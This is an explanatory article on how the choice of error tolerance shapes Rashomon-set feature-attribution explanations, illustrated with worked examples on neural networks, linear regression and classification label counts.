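# How to choose the error tolerance for Rashomon-set explanations

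## Good models that give different explanations

Feature attribution methods explain the predictions of machine-learning models. For a single prediction, they give each input feature a number that shows how far it moved the prediction up or down. Analysts use these numbers to check what a model relies on, choose between candidate models, or form hypotheses about the process behind the data.

All of these uses face the same difficulty: for many data sets, numerous models predict about equally well, but their attributions can contradict each other. An analyst who trains and explains one model therefore reports only one of several almost equally well-supported explanations. One remedy is to consider every model whose error stays within a chosen limit, called the error tolerance, and to report only the claims about the features that are true of all of them. A larger tolerance admits more models,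 so fewer claims hold for all of them.

### The Rashomon effect

Leo Breiman (2001) named the Rashomon effect after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same incident. Breiman's simplest illustration is a linear regression that may use five out of 30 candidate variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three such equations. No variable appears in all three, and only x8 appears in two, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random starting weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, each of which gave a different picture of the data. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect,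 and the Occam Dilemma*, points out that the statisticians McCullagh and Nelder had already described the effect in 1989.

Evidence on explanations stayed largely anecdotal for another two decades. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) then measured the effect on a larger scale in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*. They trained 100 small networks on each of three tabular data sets and 20 text classifiers on a set of news articles, varying only the random initial weights within each data set. From each group they kept the models whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. On a data set for identifying the variety of a dry bean from 16 measurements, 99 networks remained, with an average accuracy of 0.89, a standard deviation of 0.01 and nearly indistinguishable output probabilities. Yet their lists of most important features often differed a great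 deal. The size of the difference depended on the metric. For some gradient-based attribution methods, the numerical distance between attributions was small on the simpler tabular data. Comparisons of the top features showed large differences in nearly all cases.

### Loss, model class and Rashomon set

To say which models are good, one needs a measure of error. A loss function ℓ turns the difference between a prediction and the true outcome into a number, and for regression the usual choice is the squared difference. The loss of a model h on a data set of N examples is the average

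L(h) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).

A model class H is the set of models the analyst will consider, such as all linear regressions on a given list of features. The loss minimiser is the model in the class with the lowest loss on the sample. The best-in-class model has the lowest expected loss on the population the sample came from, and it is usually a different model. It is unknown because finding it would require the entire population. The loss minimiser is only an estimate of it, and a different sample would probably have produced a different estimate.

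The Rashomon set contains all models in the class whose loss on the data is at most the tolerance ε:

R(ε) = { h in H : L(h) ≤ ε }.

The excess tolerance is the tolerance minus the lowest loss, and the relative tolerance is the excess tolerance divided by the lowest loss. If the lowest loss is 0.20 and the tolerance is 0.21, the excess tolerance is 0.01 and the relative tolerance is 5%.

Authors differ in which of these quantities they call ε. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, admit every model whose loss is at most ε above that of a chosen reference model. The reference may be a decision rule already in use, such as a flowchart for predicting the severity of injuries in an emergency room. If the reference is the model with the lowest loss, their ε is an excess tolerance. When the lowest loss is 0.20, an ε of 0.05 is generous as a limit on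 the excess, but no model qualifies if it is a limit on the loss itself.

Fisher and colleagues used the Rashomon set to study how much good models can differ in their dependence on a variable. They measured a model's dependence by scrambling the variable and dividing the resulting loss by the original loss, so a value of 2 means scrambling doubles the loss. They reported the lowest and highest values over the set. They applied this method to COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and concluded from the ranges that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score.

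Knowing the range of each feature's importance across models may not be enough to tell which of two features matters more. Suppose two features have importances of 3 and 2 in one model, and 5 and 4 in another. Their ranges, 3 to 5 and 2 to 4, overlap, although the first feature is more important in both models. To find such agreement, one has to compare the features within each model before comparing the models.

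### Attributions, backgrounds and gaps

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, starts from the model's average prediction on a set of reference data and replaces the reference values with those of the case being explained, one feature at a time. It assigns each feature the average change in the prediction when that feature is replaced, taken over all possible orders of replacement.

The reference data are the background, B. The gap is the prediction for the case x minus the average prediction on the background:

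G(h, x, B) = h(x) − average of h(z) over z in B.

The attributions φ₁, φ₂ and so on are signed and add up to the gap, so they explain why this prediction is so much higher or lower than the average on the background. Changing the background changes the comparison, and the attributions change with it. For example, an applicant's credit score may be low compared with those of all customers but high compared with those of rejected applicants.

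SHAP is also linear in the model, so a feature's attribution for the averaged predictions of several models equals that feature's average attribution across the models.

### Four networks and one prediction

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2023), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, developed the approach of reporting only what holds throughout the Rashomon set. They motivate it with an artificial regression problem whose correct answer is easy to work out. The example exists in more than one version, with different numbers. In the later version, from 2024, the data are 1,000 points with four features, each normally distributed with variance 1. The features x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.75, and the outcome is

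y = −8 cos(x1 − x2) cos(x1 + x2) + 1.5 x3 + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The feature x4 is a dummy with no influence on the outcome. Exchanging x1 and x2 leaves the formula as it was, so neither can matter more than the other when their values are equal.

An analyst with real data would not know the true attributions, but here they follow from a trigonometric identity, which turns the first term into −4 cos(2x1) − 4 cos(2x2). Each feature then contributes separately. At the point where all four features equal π/2, the noise-free outcome is 10.36, against a population average of about −1.08. The gap of 11.44 divides into 4.54 for x1, 4.54 for x2, 2.36 for x3 and nothing for x4.

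Laberge trained five neural networks independently on these data. Their root-mean-square test errors were 0.471, 0.512, 0.525, 0.585 and 0.62, while the outcome had a standard deviation of 4.91. Laberge discarded the network with an error of 0.62 because it was significantly worse than the best one in a statistical test on paired errors. The other four predicted values between 9.05 and 10.05 at the chosen point, and their average predictions on the training data, which served as the background, were between −1.07 and −1.00. The gap between the prediction at the point and the average prediction was therefore positive and similar in size in all four.

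The four networks' attributions were less alike. In three of the networks, x2 had a larger attribution than x1. In the second best network, which had an error of 0.512, x1 had the larger attribution.

A common way to deal with such differences is to average them out. Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues, in *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*, average the predictions of the networks, explain the resulting average model, and report the variance of each attribution across the networks as a measure of confidence. Schulz, Poyiadzi and Santos-Rodriguez (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations*, average ranks instead. They use LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a complex model's behaviour near a single case. They fit many such linear models, rank the coefficients in each from smallest to largest, and report each feature's mean rank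 and its ordinal consensus, a score that is 1 when all the ranks are the same and approaches 0 when they split between the extremes. Laberge and colleagues adapted the procedure to SHAP and ranked the attributions by absolute value, so a feature with a large negative value ranks near the top instead of near the bottom.

Applied to the four networks, with ranks from 0 for the least important feature to 3 for the most important, the two methods give these results:

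| Feature | True attribution | Attribution in the average model | Variance | Mean rank | Ordinal consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2 | 4.54 | 4.59 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 0.83 |
| x1 | 4.54 | 3.98 | 0.35 | 2.25 | 0.83 |
| x3 | 2.36 | 2.22 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| x4 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Both methods ranked x2 above x1, although nothing in the formula that generated the data supports that order. They made this mistake even though the average model had a test error of 0.43, lower than that of any single network.

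A reader would get little warning from the accompanying scores. The variance is highest for x1 and x2, so a cautious reader might distrust everything about these two features, although both have larger attributions than x3 in all four networks. The ordinal consensus, by contrast, can make a ranking look more reliable than it is. A standard formula reproduces the scores in the table. For each boundary between neighbouring ranks, it takes the smaller of the shares of networks on the two sides. It then adds up these shares, multiplies the sum by two thirds and subtracts the result from 1. With one network in four on the far side of one boundary, the score is 1 − (2/3 × 0.25), or 0.83. If the networks had split two against two over x1 and x2, it would still have been 0.67. It is hard to see where a user should draw the line between trusting a ranking and ignoring it, which is one of Laberge and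 colleagues' main objections to both methods.

A three-to-one majority is also weak evidence by itself. If each of four networks ranked two equally important features in either order with equal probability, a majority of at least three to one would occur 10 out of 16 times on average.

### Statements that hold in every good model

The alternative is to break an explanation into statements that are each true or false of a given model, and keep only those that are true of every model in the Rashomon set. This agreement is called consensus. If any model in the set contradicts a statement, the analyst abstains, which means making no claim either way.

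An explanation of a single prediction involves three kinds of statement, and the order in which one checks them matters.

- **The sign of the gap.** The prediction is above the background average, G(h, x, B) > 0, or below it. If the sign differs between two good models, their attributions answer opposite questions and there is no point in comparing them.
- **The sign of an attribution.** Feature j raised the prediction, φⱼ > 0, or lowered it. Features whose sign varies within the Rashomon set drop out of the explanation at this stage.
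- **Relative importance.** Feature i matters no more than feature j in this prediction, |φᵢ| ≤ |φⱼ|. This comparison covers only the features that passed the check on signs.

In the example, the gap is positive in all four networks, so it makes sense to ask why the prediction is so high in each of them. The attributions of x1, x2 and x3 are positive in every network. The attribution of x4 is positive in some networks and negative in others, so x4 drops out, even though it ranked last every time, with a mean rank of exactly 0. All four networks rank both x1 and x2 above x3. They disagree on the order of x1 and x2, so that pair stays unranked, which is correct given the symmetry of the formula.

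The result is a partial order, which may leave some pairs of features unranked, whereas the averaging methods produce a total order, which ranks every pair. Rankings chain together in both kinds of order. If x3 is below x2 and x2 is below a third feature in every good model, then x3 is below that feature in every good model, so requiring all good models to agree can never produce a cycle.

A Hasse diagram is the usual way to draw a partial order. Each feature is a point, and arrows lead from more important features to less important ones. The diagram leaves out any arrow that a chain of other arrows already implies. Two features with no directed path between them are unranked relative to each other. The diagram for the four networks has three points and two arrows, from x1 to x3 and from x2 to x3.

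With four networks one can simply inspect them all. A Rashomon set usually contains infinitely many models, and there the check becomes a search for the worst case. Once the signs sᵢ and sⱼ of two attributions are settled, |φᵢ| equals sᵢφᵢ, and feature i is no more important than feature j in every good model exactly when the largest value of

sᵢφᵢ(h, x, B) − sⱼφⱼ(h, x, B)

over all h in R(ε) is at most zero. Laberge and colleagues work with three model classes for which this search is tractable: additive models, which sum one separate function per feature, kernel ridge regression, a method for fitting smooth curves, and random forests, which average many decision trees. The same idea applies to global importance, a feature's overall weight in a model across many cases. Global importance is never negative, so relative importance is the only statement left to check.

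Agreement among a few trained networks is weaker evidence than agreement throughout a model class. If the order of x1 and x2 were random in each network, all four networks would show the same order one time in eight, and the analyst would report a false ranking with full consensus. But for every network in the complete class of networks of this shape, there is another with the weights of x1 and x2 exchanged. Because the data are symmetric in these features apart from sampling error, the two networks have almost the same loss. A Rashomon set that covers the whole class and allows losses slightly above the lowest will therefore contain both orders.

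### How consensus relates to averaging

Laberge and colleagues prove that consensus and averaging cannot give conflicting feature rankings for an ensemble of M models from the class if two conditions hold. The tolerance must be at least as high as the largest loss among the M models, so that the whole ensemble lies inside the Rashomon set, and the attribution method must be linear in the model, as SHAP is. Then, if the consensus order places feature i at or below feature j, i is also at or below j in the ranking of the average model and in the ranking by mean rank.

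For mean ranks this is immediate. Feature i ranks no higher than j in each model of the ensemble, so its average rank is no higher either. For the average model, which we can write as h̄, linearity makes each attribution the mean of the separate attributions. All the attributions of a given feature have the same sign, because the feature passed the check on signs, and so nothing cancels when one averages them. Hence

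|φᵢ(h̄)| = (1/M) Σ |φᵢ(hₖ)| ≤ (1/M) Σ |φⱼ(hₖ)| = |φⱼ(h̄)|.

The argument would fail without the check on signs. Suppose that feature j has an attribution of +2 in one model and −2 in another, while feature i has +1 in both. Feature j has the larger absolute attribution in each model, but in the average model j has 0 and i has 1, which reverses the order. This is a good reason to leave out features such as x4 even when their place in the order looks certain.

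An analyst who switches from averaging to consensus will therefore lose some rankings but never see one reversed, as long as every model in the ensemble is in the Rashomon set. Both methods can still agree on a wrong ranking, because all the good models may share the same error. If the analyst had included the discarded fifth network, which is outside the set, the average could have contradicted the consensus of the other four.

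The explanation then depends on which models belong to the set. With a limit of 0.50 on the test error, only the best network in the example would have qualified. The analyst would have reported a total order of all four features, with x2 at the top, and seen no sign of a problem. With a limit of 0.52, the second-best network joins the set, and x1 and x2 can no longer be ranked against each other. Laberge's significance test put the limit between 0.585 and 0.62, while Müller and colleagues set theirs at a 5% difference in accuracy from the best model. The definition of a Rashomon set doesn't specify a limit, so the analyst has to decide how much worse than the best a model may be and still count as good.

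## Deciding what the explanation is for and how the tolerance is measured

### One deployed model, or what the data show

The error tolerance, or how much worse than the best model a model may be, depends first on what the explanation is about. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan applicant, who asks why. That model's attributions describe how it computed the applicant's score. Another model might predict repayment almost as well and rank the features differently, but it played no part in the decision, so its ranking does not make the first one wrong. The right answer to the applicant is the deployed model's full ranking, and there is no reason to abstain from ranking features on which other models disagree.

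In the 2024 version, Laberge raises the objection that there is no reason to withhold statements that are true of the loss minimiser if people will use that model anyway. Laberge answers that a model with only a slightly higher loss may contradict some of these statements, which makes them untrustworthy. This is a good argument if the explanation is meant to describe the data. A researcher who wants to know which features of a house go with a high price is not particularly interested in the fitted model. The data barely favour that model over others with nearly the same loss, so if one of those reverses a ranking, the data do not settle it. The argument fails for the loan applicant, because the statement is about the deployed model and remains true of it even if other models contradict it.

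Some questions about a deployed model still require comparing it with others. Fisher and colleagues wanted to know what COMPAS relies on, but the model is proprietary, so they had to fit their own models to its scores. When several such models reproduce the scores about equally well, a contradiction between them matters. An auditor may also want to know whether a developer picked a model because of its explanation. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026), a study of software that automatically trains and compares many models, calls this risk explanation hackability. A bank could choose, from many equally accurate models, one in which an embarrassing feature ranks low. The ranking would be correct for that model, so an auditor would need to see the other good models to learn that the bank could have chosen differently.

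The purpose also determines whether a high tolerance helps or hurts. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) uses Rashomon sets to judge whether a simple model could replace a complex one. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) uses them to look for models that treat demographic groups more equally. Both need only one suitable model, so admitting more models improves the chances of finding it, and Dai and colleagues suggest that companies may want to set the tolerance as high as possible. But a single contradicting model removes a statement from a consensus explanation, so a tolerance that suits a search for fairer models may leave very little to report.

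### Absolute, excess and relative tolerance

An analyst looking for consensus also needs to choose a scale for the tolerance. With squared loss, the root-mean-square error (RMSE) often causes confusion. Many studies report it because it has the same units as the outcome, but the loss is its square. A model with 5% more RMSE therefore has 10.25% more squared error (1.05² = 1.1025). In general, a relative tolerance of r on the RMSE corresponds to 2r + r² on the squared error. Conversely, 5% more squared error allows only about 2.5% more RMSE.

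The test errors of the five networks from the 2024 example show how much this can matter:

| RMSE | Squared error | Excess over the best | Increase in RMSE | Increase in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.471 | 0.222 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.512 | 0.262 | 0.040 | 8.7% | 18.2% |
| 0.525 | 0.276 | 0.054 | 11.5% | 24.2% |
| 0.585 | 0.342 | 0.120 | 24.2% | 54.3% |
| 0.620 | 0.384 | 0.163 | 31.6% | 73.3% |

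With a relative tolerance of 15% on the RMSE, three networks qualify, and x1 and x2 stay unranked. With 15% on the squared error, only the best network qualifies, and x2 ranks first.

Relative and absolute tolerances are also easy to confuse in classification. If the best model is 90% accurate, its error rate is 10%. A relative tolerance of 5% allows error rates up to 10.5%. An absolute tolerance of five percentage points allows error rates up to 15%, which is a relative tolerance of 50%.

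An excess tolerance depends on the units of the outcome. Recording prices in thousands of dollars instead of dollars divides every squared error by a million, so the tolerance must be divided by a million too. It also depends on whether the loss is an average or a total. With 1,000 data points, an excess of 0.01 in the average squared error is an excess of 10 in the sum. A relative tolerance avoids both problems. But when the lowest loss is zero, as it can be for a very flexible neural network on its training data, any percentage of it is also zero, so only models that fit the data perfectly would qualify.

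Setting an absolute tolerance below the lowest loss in the class leaves the Rashomon set empty. This is worse than having too few models, because every statement is true of all members of an empty set. A program that reports each statement unless it finds a model that contradicts it would report both that x1 matters more than x2 and that x2 matters more than x1.

An analyst can easily make this mistake by taking the limit from a different kind of model. In the 2024 version, Laberge fitted an additive model to the logarithms of the sale prices of 1,460 houses. The lowest RMSE in the additive class was 0.141 on these training data. Gradient boosting, a more flexible method that adds up many small decision trees, had a test error of 0.127. An analyst who used that test error as a benchmark and set the limit at 0.13 would find no additive model that met it on the training data.

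Some methods minimise a regularised loss, which adds a penalty for complexity to the prediction error. For kernel ridge regression, Laberge applies the tolerance to this sum, so a less accurate model can qualify if it is smooth enough. The sum has no natural unit and its size depends on how strongly the analyst penalises complexity, so a tolerance set as a percentage of it does not correspond to any fixed amount of prediction error.

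Suppose the loss minimiser has a squared error of 0.18 and a penalty of 0.02, for a total of 0.20. A relative tolerance of 5% sets the limit at 0.21. A smoother model with a penalty of 0.005 can then have a squared error of up to 0.205, about 14% more than the loss minimiser's, while a rougher model with a penalty of 0.03 can have at most 0.18. In general, the tolerance guarantees only that no admitted model has a squared error above 0.21. An analyst who uses such a tolerance should therefore also report the largest prediction error in the set, excluding the penalty.

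### The data and the model class

The loss also depends on the data used to compute it. Semenova and colleagues define the Rashomon set by the loss on the training data. Laberge compared the five networks on test data, but used training data for the houses because the competition organisers who supplied the data withheld the test prices. The additive model's RMSE was 0.141 on the training data and 0.150 on the test data, so a limit of 0.145 would admit the model only if the loss is computed on the training data.

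Training loss tends to understate the error of models that have fitted the noise in the sample. In a very flexible class, the model with the lowest training loss may have memorised the outcomes, and an excess or relative tolerance would then measure every other model against it. Held-out samples avoid this problem but are usually smaller, so they give less precise estimates of loss.

A result by Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, makes the difference more exact. Take a model whose population loss is at most η, with losses between 0 and b. Its loss on a sample of n examples is at most η + t with a probability of at least

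1 − exp(−2n(t/b)²).

For losses between 0 and 1, a sample of 1,000 and a margin t of 0.05, this is about 99.3%. The guarantee applies to a model fixed before anyone looks at the sample. A trained network meets that condition on held-out data but not on its training data.

The choice of model class, which may be as narrow as decision trees of a given depth or combine several families, can matter just as much. With an absolute tolerance, enlarging the class can only add models to the Rashomon set, so it can remove statements but never restore them. With an excess or relative tolerance, a larger class may also contain a better model, which lowers the error limit and can exclude models that used to qualify. In the housing example, the additive model's test RMSE is 18% higher than that of gradient boosting, and its squared error is about 40% higher. Under a relative tolerance of 5%, it would qualify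 in a class of additive models but not in one that also includes gradient boosting.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared models from several families and admitted every one whose squared error was within 15% of the lowest. On a data set of Californian house prices, the lowest error was 0.200 and 16 models qualified, all of them boosting models. On a data set of wine ratings, the lowest error was 0.282 and 27 models qualified, 11 of them boosting models and 16 that average many decision trees. An analyst who reported consensus for the Californian data would be describing agreement within one family, even though the study tried several.

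Even with a single network architecture, the set depends on how the analyst generates the candidates. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) varied one source of randomness in training at a time. In several cases, varying the initial weights produced the widest spread of accuracies, so fewer networks fell within a fixed distance of the best. Varying the order of the training data, or which units were randomly switched off during training, gave more similar accuracies and larger sets. On two easier image data sets, every trained network qualified even at a small tolerance, so raising it could not add any more, although the full model class may have contained many others.

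### How fast the set grows

For a complete model class, a small increase in the tolerance can enlarge the Rashomon set enormously. Semenova and colleagues measure the set's size by its Rashomon volume, which for models with numerical parameters is the volume of parameter space that the set occupies. Dividing this by the volume of the whole class gives the Rashomon ratio, the fraction of the class that is in the set. If the class is a finite list of equally weighted models, the ratio is the number of models in the set divided by the number in the class.

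For linear regression with p parameters, they derive an exact formula for the volume:

V = [π^(p/2) / Γ(p/2 + 1)] × t^(p/2) × Π 1/√(σᵢ² + C).

Here t is the excess tolerance on the total squared error plus the penalty, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The σᵢ measure how much the features vary in each direction, and C is the strength of the penalty, which is zero for ordinary least squares. For a given data set, the volume is proportional to t^(p/2) because the loss rises with the square of the distance from the loss minimiser. Doubling the excess tolerance lets each parameter move √2 times as far, so with p parameters the volume grows by a factor of 2^(p/2), which is 1,024 for 20 parameters.

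The formula does not include the outcomes, so two data sets with the same features have Rashomon sets of the same volume at the same excess tolerance, even if one outcome is almost pure noise and the other is easy to predict. With a relative tolerance, the volume also depends on the lowest loss. If the lowest loss is four times as high, a tolerance of 5% gives four times the excess, and for least squares with 20 parameters the volume is 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as large.

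This growth is easy to miss on the absolute scale. If the lowest loss is 0.20, moving the tolerance from 0.21 to 0.22 raises it by less than 5% but doubles the excess over the lowest loss, from 0.01 to 0.02. The growth also means that nearly all the volume lies close to the limit. With 20 parameters, models whose excess loss is less than half the maximum allowed make up only 1/1,024 of the set.

For classification with two possible outcomes, Dai and colleagues counted all the ways to label N records, whatever kind of model might produce the labels. They start from the best possible classifier, which knows the true probability pᵢ of a positive outcome for each record and predicts the more likely outcome. Reversing one of its predictions costs wᵢ = |2pᵢ − 1| in expected accuracy for that record. The cost is zero if the outcome is a coin toss and 0.8 if the probability is 90%. A labelling belongs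 to the set if the costs of its reversals, averaged over all N records, are at most ε, which here is an excess tolerance. They prove that, as N grows,

(1/N) log |R(ε)| → log B(ε),

so the size of the set behaves like B(ε)^N. The base B is 1 when the tolerance is zero and rises towards 2, at which point all 2^N labellings qualify. It depends on how the costs are distributed:

log B(ε) = ∫₀^ε C(x) dx,

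where C(x) is the value of c that solves ∫₀¹ w f(w) / (1 + e^(cw)) dw = x, and f is the density of the costs. If the costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, B(ε) is close to exp(π√(ε/3)) for small tolerances, so quadrupling the tolerance roughly squares the size of the set. On German Credit, a data set of 1,000 loan applicants, raising the tolerance from 0.005 to 0.02 increased the size from about 5 × 10⁶⁵ to 6 × 10¹¹⁹.

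The theorem assumes that N is large, that the costs have a continuous distribution with positive density between 0 and 1, and that the tolerance is less than half the average cost. Dai and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for their three data sets, where the average cost was between 0.50 and 0.74 and the tolerance was at most 0.02. The assumptions may fail for very small data sets, for data with only a few discrete features, or when most outcomes have a probability close to one half. The true probabilities are unknown in practice, so Dai and colleagues estimated them with logistic regression.

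These counts depend heavily on how one measures error. Semenova and colleagues give a formula that counts every departure from an observed outcome as one full error and applies to model classes that can produce any labelling. For 1,000 records and a tolerance of 0.02, it gives about 3 × 10⁴¹ labellings, far fewer than 6 × 10¹¹⁹. Reversing the prediction for a record whose outcome is nearly a coin toss barely lowers expected accuracy, so many more reversals fit within the same tolerance under that measure.

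A set of all possible labellings is also much larger than any class an analyst would normally use. Dai and colleagues show that when N is large, the average labelling in their set uses nearly all of the tolerance. When they sampled linear models instead, the qualifying models used on average only about 40% of the tolerance on German Credit, 15% on the Adult census data set, and 2% on a set of health records.

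### Why size does not measure disagreement

A larger set does not necessarily contain more disagreement, because adding records increases the number of labellings without making any single prediction less certain. At a tolerance of 0.02, the average labelling in the German Credit set reversed 12% of the best classifier's predictions. For the health records it reversed only 5%, although with 184,308 records the same theorem implies a set of more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ labellings.

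Volume has the same weakness. When the excess tolerance doubles in a regression with 20 parameters, the volume grows 1,024-fold, but the range of each coefficient grows by only 41%. A ranking can stay the same over that increase if its margin is comfortable, but it may change long before the tolerance doubles if the margin is narrow.

The size of a Rashomon set can also mislead because different parameters may describe the same model. Swapping two hidden units of a neural network, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but no predictions or SHAP attributions. These copies increase the set's volume without adding any disagreement between models. Semenova and colleagues therefore also define a pattern Rashomon ratio, which groups models that make the same predictions on the data.

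That grouping can combine models that have different explanations. Their example is a model that includes a person's age in both years and days. One can shift weight from one feature to the other without changing any prediction, so all these models count as one pattern. Yet SHAP would credit age in years in one model and age in days in another. The count by Dai and colleagues has the same problem, because it treats two models as identical if they assign the same labels.

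*Equally Good, Yet Different* measures disagreement about features directly. For each feature, it computes the share of models in the set that rank the feature among their k most important. The hackability score is 1 minus the highest share. In the four-network example, x2 ranks first in three of the four networks, so the score is 0.25 with k = 1. With k = 2 the score is zero because x1 and x2 are in the top two of every network, even though the networks still disagree about which matters more.

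## How statements disappear as the tolerance grows

### Why a lost statement never returns

For a fixed model class, data set and loss, raising the tolerance can only remove statements. Every model with a loss of at most 0.21 also has a loss of at most 0.22, so the Rashomon set at the lower tolerance lies inside the set at the higher one. Any statement that is true of all models in the larger set is therefore also true of all models in the smaller one.

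A statement's breaking tolerance, the point at which it drops out, is the excess loss of the best model that contradicts it. In the four-network example, the ranking of x2 above x1 breaks at an excess of 0.040 in squared test error, where the second-best network joins the set. Adding the third and fourth networks doesn't restore the statement, even though x2 ranks above x1 in both, as it does in the best network.

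Measures that count how many models agree behave differently. *Equally Good, Yet Different* introduces a hackability score and computes it at seven tolerances from 1% to 25%. This score can fall as the tolerance rises. For the top-ranked feature in the four-network example, the score is 0 with only the best network, 0.5 with two networks, 0.33 with three and 0.25 with all four. An analyst who looked only at the last three values might conclude that a higher tolerance makes the explanation more reliable.

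Nesting also doesn't help when comparing sets from different training procedures. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* measured disagreement as the share of held-out cases for which at least two qualifying networks predict different classes. Networks that differed only in their initial weights often disagreed more than networks that differed only in the order of their training data, even though fewer of them qualified. Neither group contains the other, so the smaller one can have more disagreement.

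A higher tolerance makes an explanation shorter but can't make it inconsistent. Although models in the Rashomon set contradict one another, the statements that remain are true of all of them, including the loss minimiser.

### When the lowest tolerance gives a complete ranking

At an excess tolerance of zero, the Rashomon set contains every model that reaches the lowest loss. If only one model does, the explanation describes that model and can rank all its features, unless two of them have equal importance. Such a tie has a breaking tolerance of zero, because even a slightly larger tolerance usually admits models that rank the two features in either order. The explanation also can't give a sign for an attribution of exactly zero.

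A small regression shows what happens when these conditions hold and when they fail. It has three features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Features 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9, and feature 3 is uncorrelated with both. The outcome also has mean 0, so the model needs no intercept. The least-squares coefficients are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3, and the lowest loss is 1, so an excess tolerance of 0.05 equals a relative tolerance of 5%.

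The case to explain is one unit above the mean on every feature, and the background is the whole data set. In a linear model, a feature's attribution is its coefficient times its distance from the background mean. The attributions are therefore 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3, and the gap is 2.1. At zero excess, the explanation contains six statements: all three attributions are positive, feature 1 ranks above feature 2, and both rank above feature 3.

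Now suppose that the correlation between features 1 and 2 is 1 instead of 0.9, so that they are copies of each other. Only the sum of their coefficients then affects the predictions, so coefficients of 1.0 and 0.8 fit exactly as well as 0 and 1.8, or 5 and −3.2. All these models minimise the loss, and the only one of the six statements that holds in all of them is that feature 3 has a positive coefficient. The other five fail even when the analyst allows no excess loss.

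Regression software may still return a single answer, which hides the problem. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients, has a unique minimiser even with duplicated features. It gives the two copies equal coefficients, and the penalty rather than the data determines their signs.

Neural networks that fit their training data perfectly also have many minimisers. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) showed that the parameter settings with zero loss usually form a continuous surface rather than isolated points. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) gives the conditions for a network with D parameters, N training examples and q outputs per example, where a perfect fit must satisfy qN equations. If D is smaller than qN, there is generally no perfect fit and only one minimiser. If D is larger, then for almost every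 data set the perfect fits either don't exist or form a surface with D − qN dimensions. A network with 10,000 parameters, one output and 1,000 training examples would have a 9,000-dimensional surface of minimisers, provided it can fit the data.

The networks in the earlier example had hidden layers of 50, 20 and 10 units, according to the draft by Laberge and colleagues. That gives them 1,491 parameters for at most 1,000 training points. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, because it requires smooth networks and their activation functions have kinks. But they have more parameters than training points, which suggests that even a tolerance equal to the lowest training loss may not single out one model.

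Some points on such a surface represent the same function, which is harmless. Others agree on the training data but differ on the mixtures of case and background values that SHAP evaluates, which can change the explanation. Most of these mixtures do not occur in the data. For gradient-based methods, *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves the stronger result that, for any binary classifier, one can construct another that predicts the same labels everywhere but whose gradients are arbitrarily different except in a tiny region around the decision boundary. The two classifiers have the same error rate, so no tolerance on it can separate them.

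When the loss has a unique minimiser, retraining gives repeatable explanations even if other good models would give different ones. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) retrained models with different random seeds and orderings of the data. SHAP explanations varied greatly between deep networks but hardly at all between support vector machines, probably because training a support vector machine is a convex problem, so each run arrives at nearly the same solution. These runs leave out models with a slightly higher loss, which may still rank the features differently.

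### The range of an attribution in linear regression

For linear regression with squared loss, one can calculate exactly how far an attribution varies at each tolerance. Let H be the data matrix, with one row per example and one column per feature, and let y be the vector of outcomes. A model with coefficients w has the loss

L(w) = (1/N) ‖y − Hw‖².

Let ŵ be the least-squares coefficients. The error y − Hw is then the least-squares error y − Hŵ minus H(w − ŵ). The least-squares error is orthogonal to every column of H, since otherwise changing a coefficient would reduce the loss further. The cross term therefore vanishes when one squares the difference, which leaves

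L(w) − L(ŵ) = (w − ŵ)ᵀ A (w − ŵ), with A = HᵀH/N.

The left-hand side is the model's excess loss. If t is the excess tolerance, the Rashomon set contains all coefficients for which the right-hand side is at most t. These form an ellipsoid centred on ŵ. Semenova and colleagues proved this for ridge regression, using the total loss instead of the average, so their formula doesn't divide by N. Laberge and colleagues extended the result to additive models, in which several columns of H describe the curve for one feature. As the tolerance rises, the ellipsoid grows but keeps its centre and shape. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) illustrates this for two features with one ellipse inside another, marking the lowest and highest coefficient in each.

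The ellipsoid is longest in the directions where the data constrain the coefficients least. In the three-feature example, raising the first coefficient by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 increases the loss by only 0.002. Raising both by 0.1 increases it by 0.038, 19 times as much. The data therefore constrain the sum of the two coefficients much more tightly than their difference.

Every statement in the example concerns the sign of a weighted sum of coefficients, aᵀw. For the attribution of feature 1, a is (1, 0, 0). For the lead of feature 1 over feature 2 it is (1, −1, 0), and for the gap it is (1, 1, 1). To find the largest and smallest values of aᵀw in the Rashomon set, Laberge and colleagues transform the ellipsoid into a sphere. They write A as CCᵀ, where C is a triangular matrix, and define z = Cᵀ(w − ŵ)/√t. The Rashomon set then consists of all z with a length of at most 1, and

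aᵀw = aᵀŵ + √t (C⁻¹a)ᵀz.

The last term is largest when z has length 1 and points in the same direction as C⁻¹a, and smallest when it points the opposite way. The range of aᵀw is therefore

aᵀŵ ± √(t × aᵀA⁻¹a).

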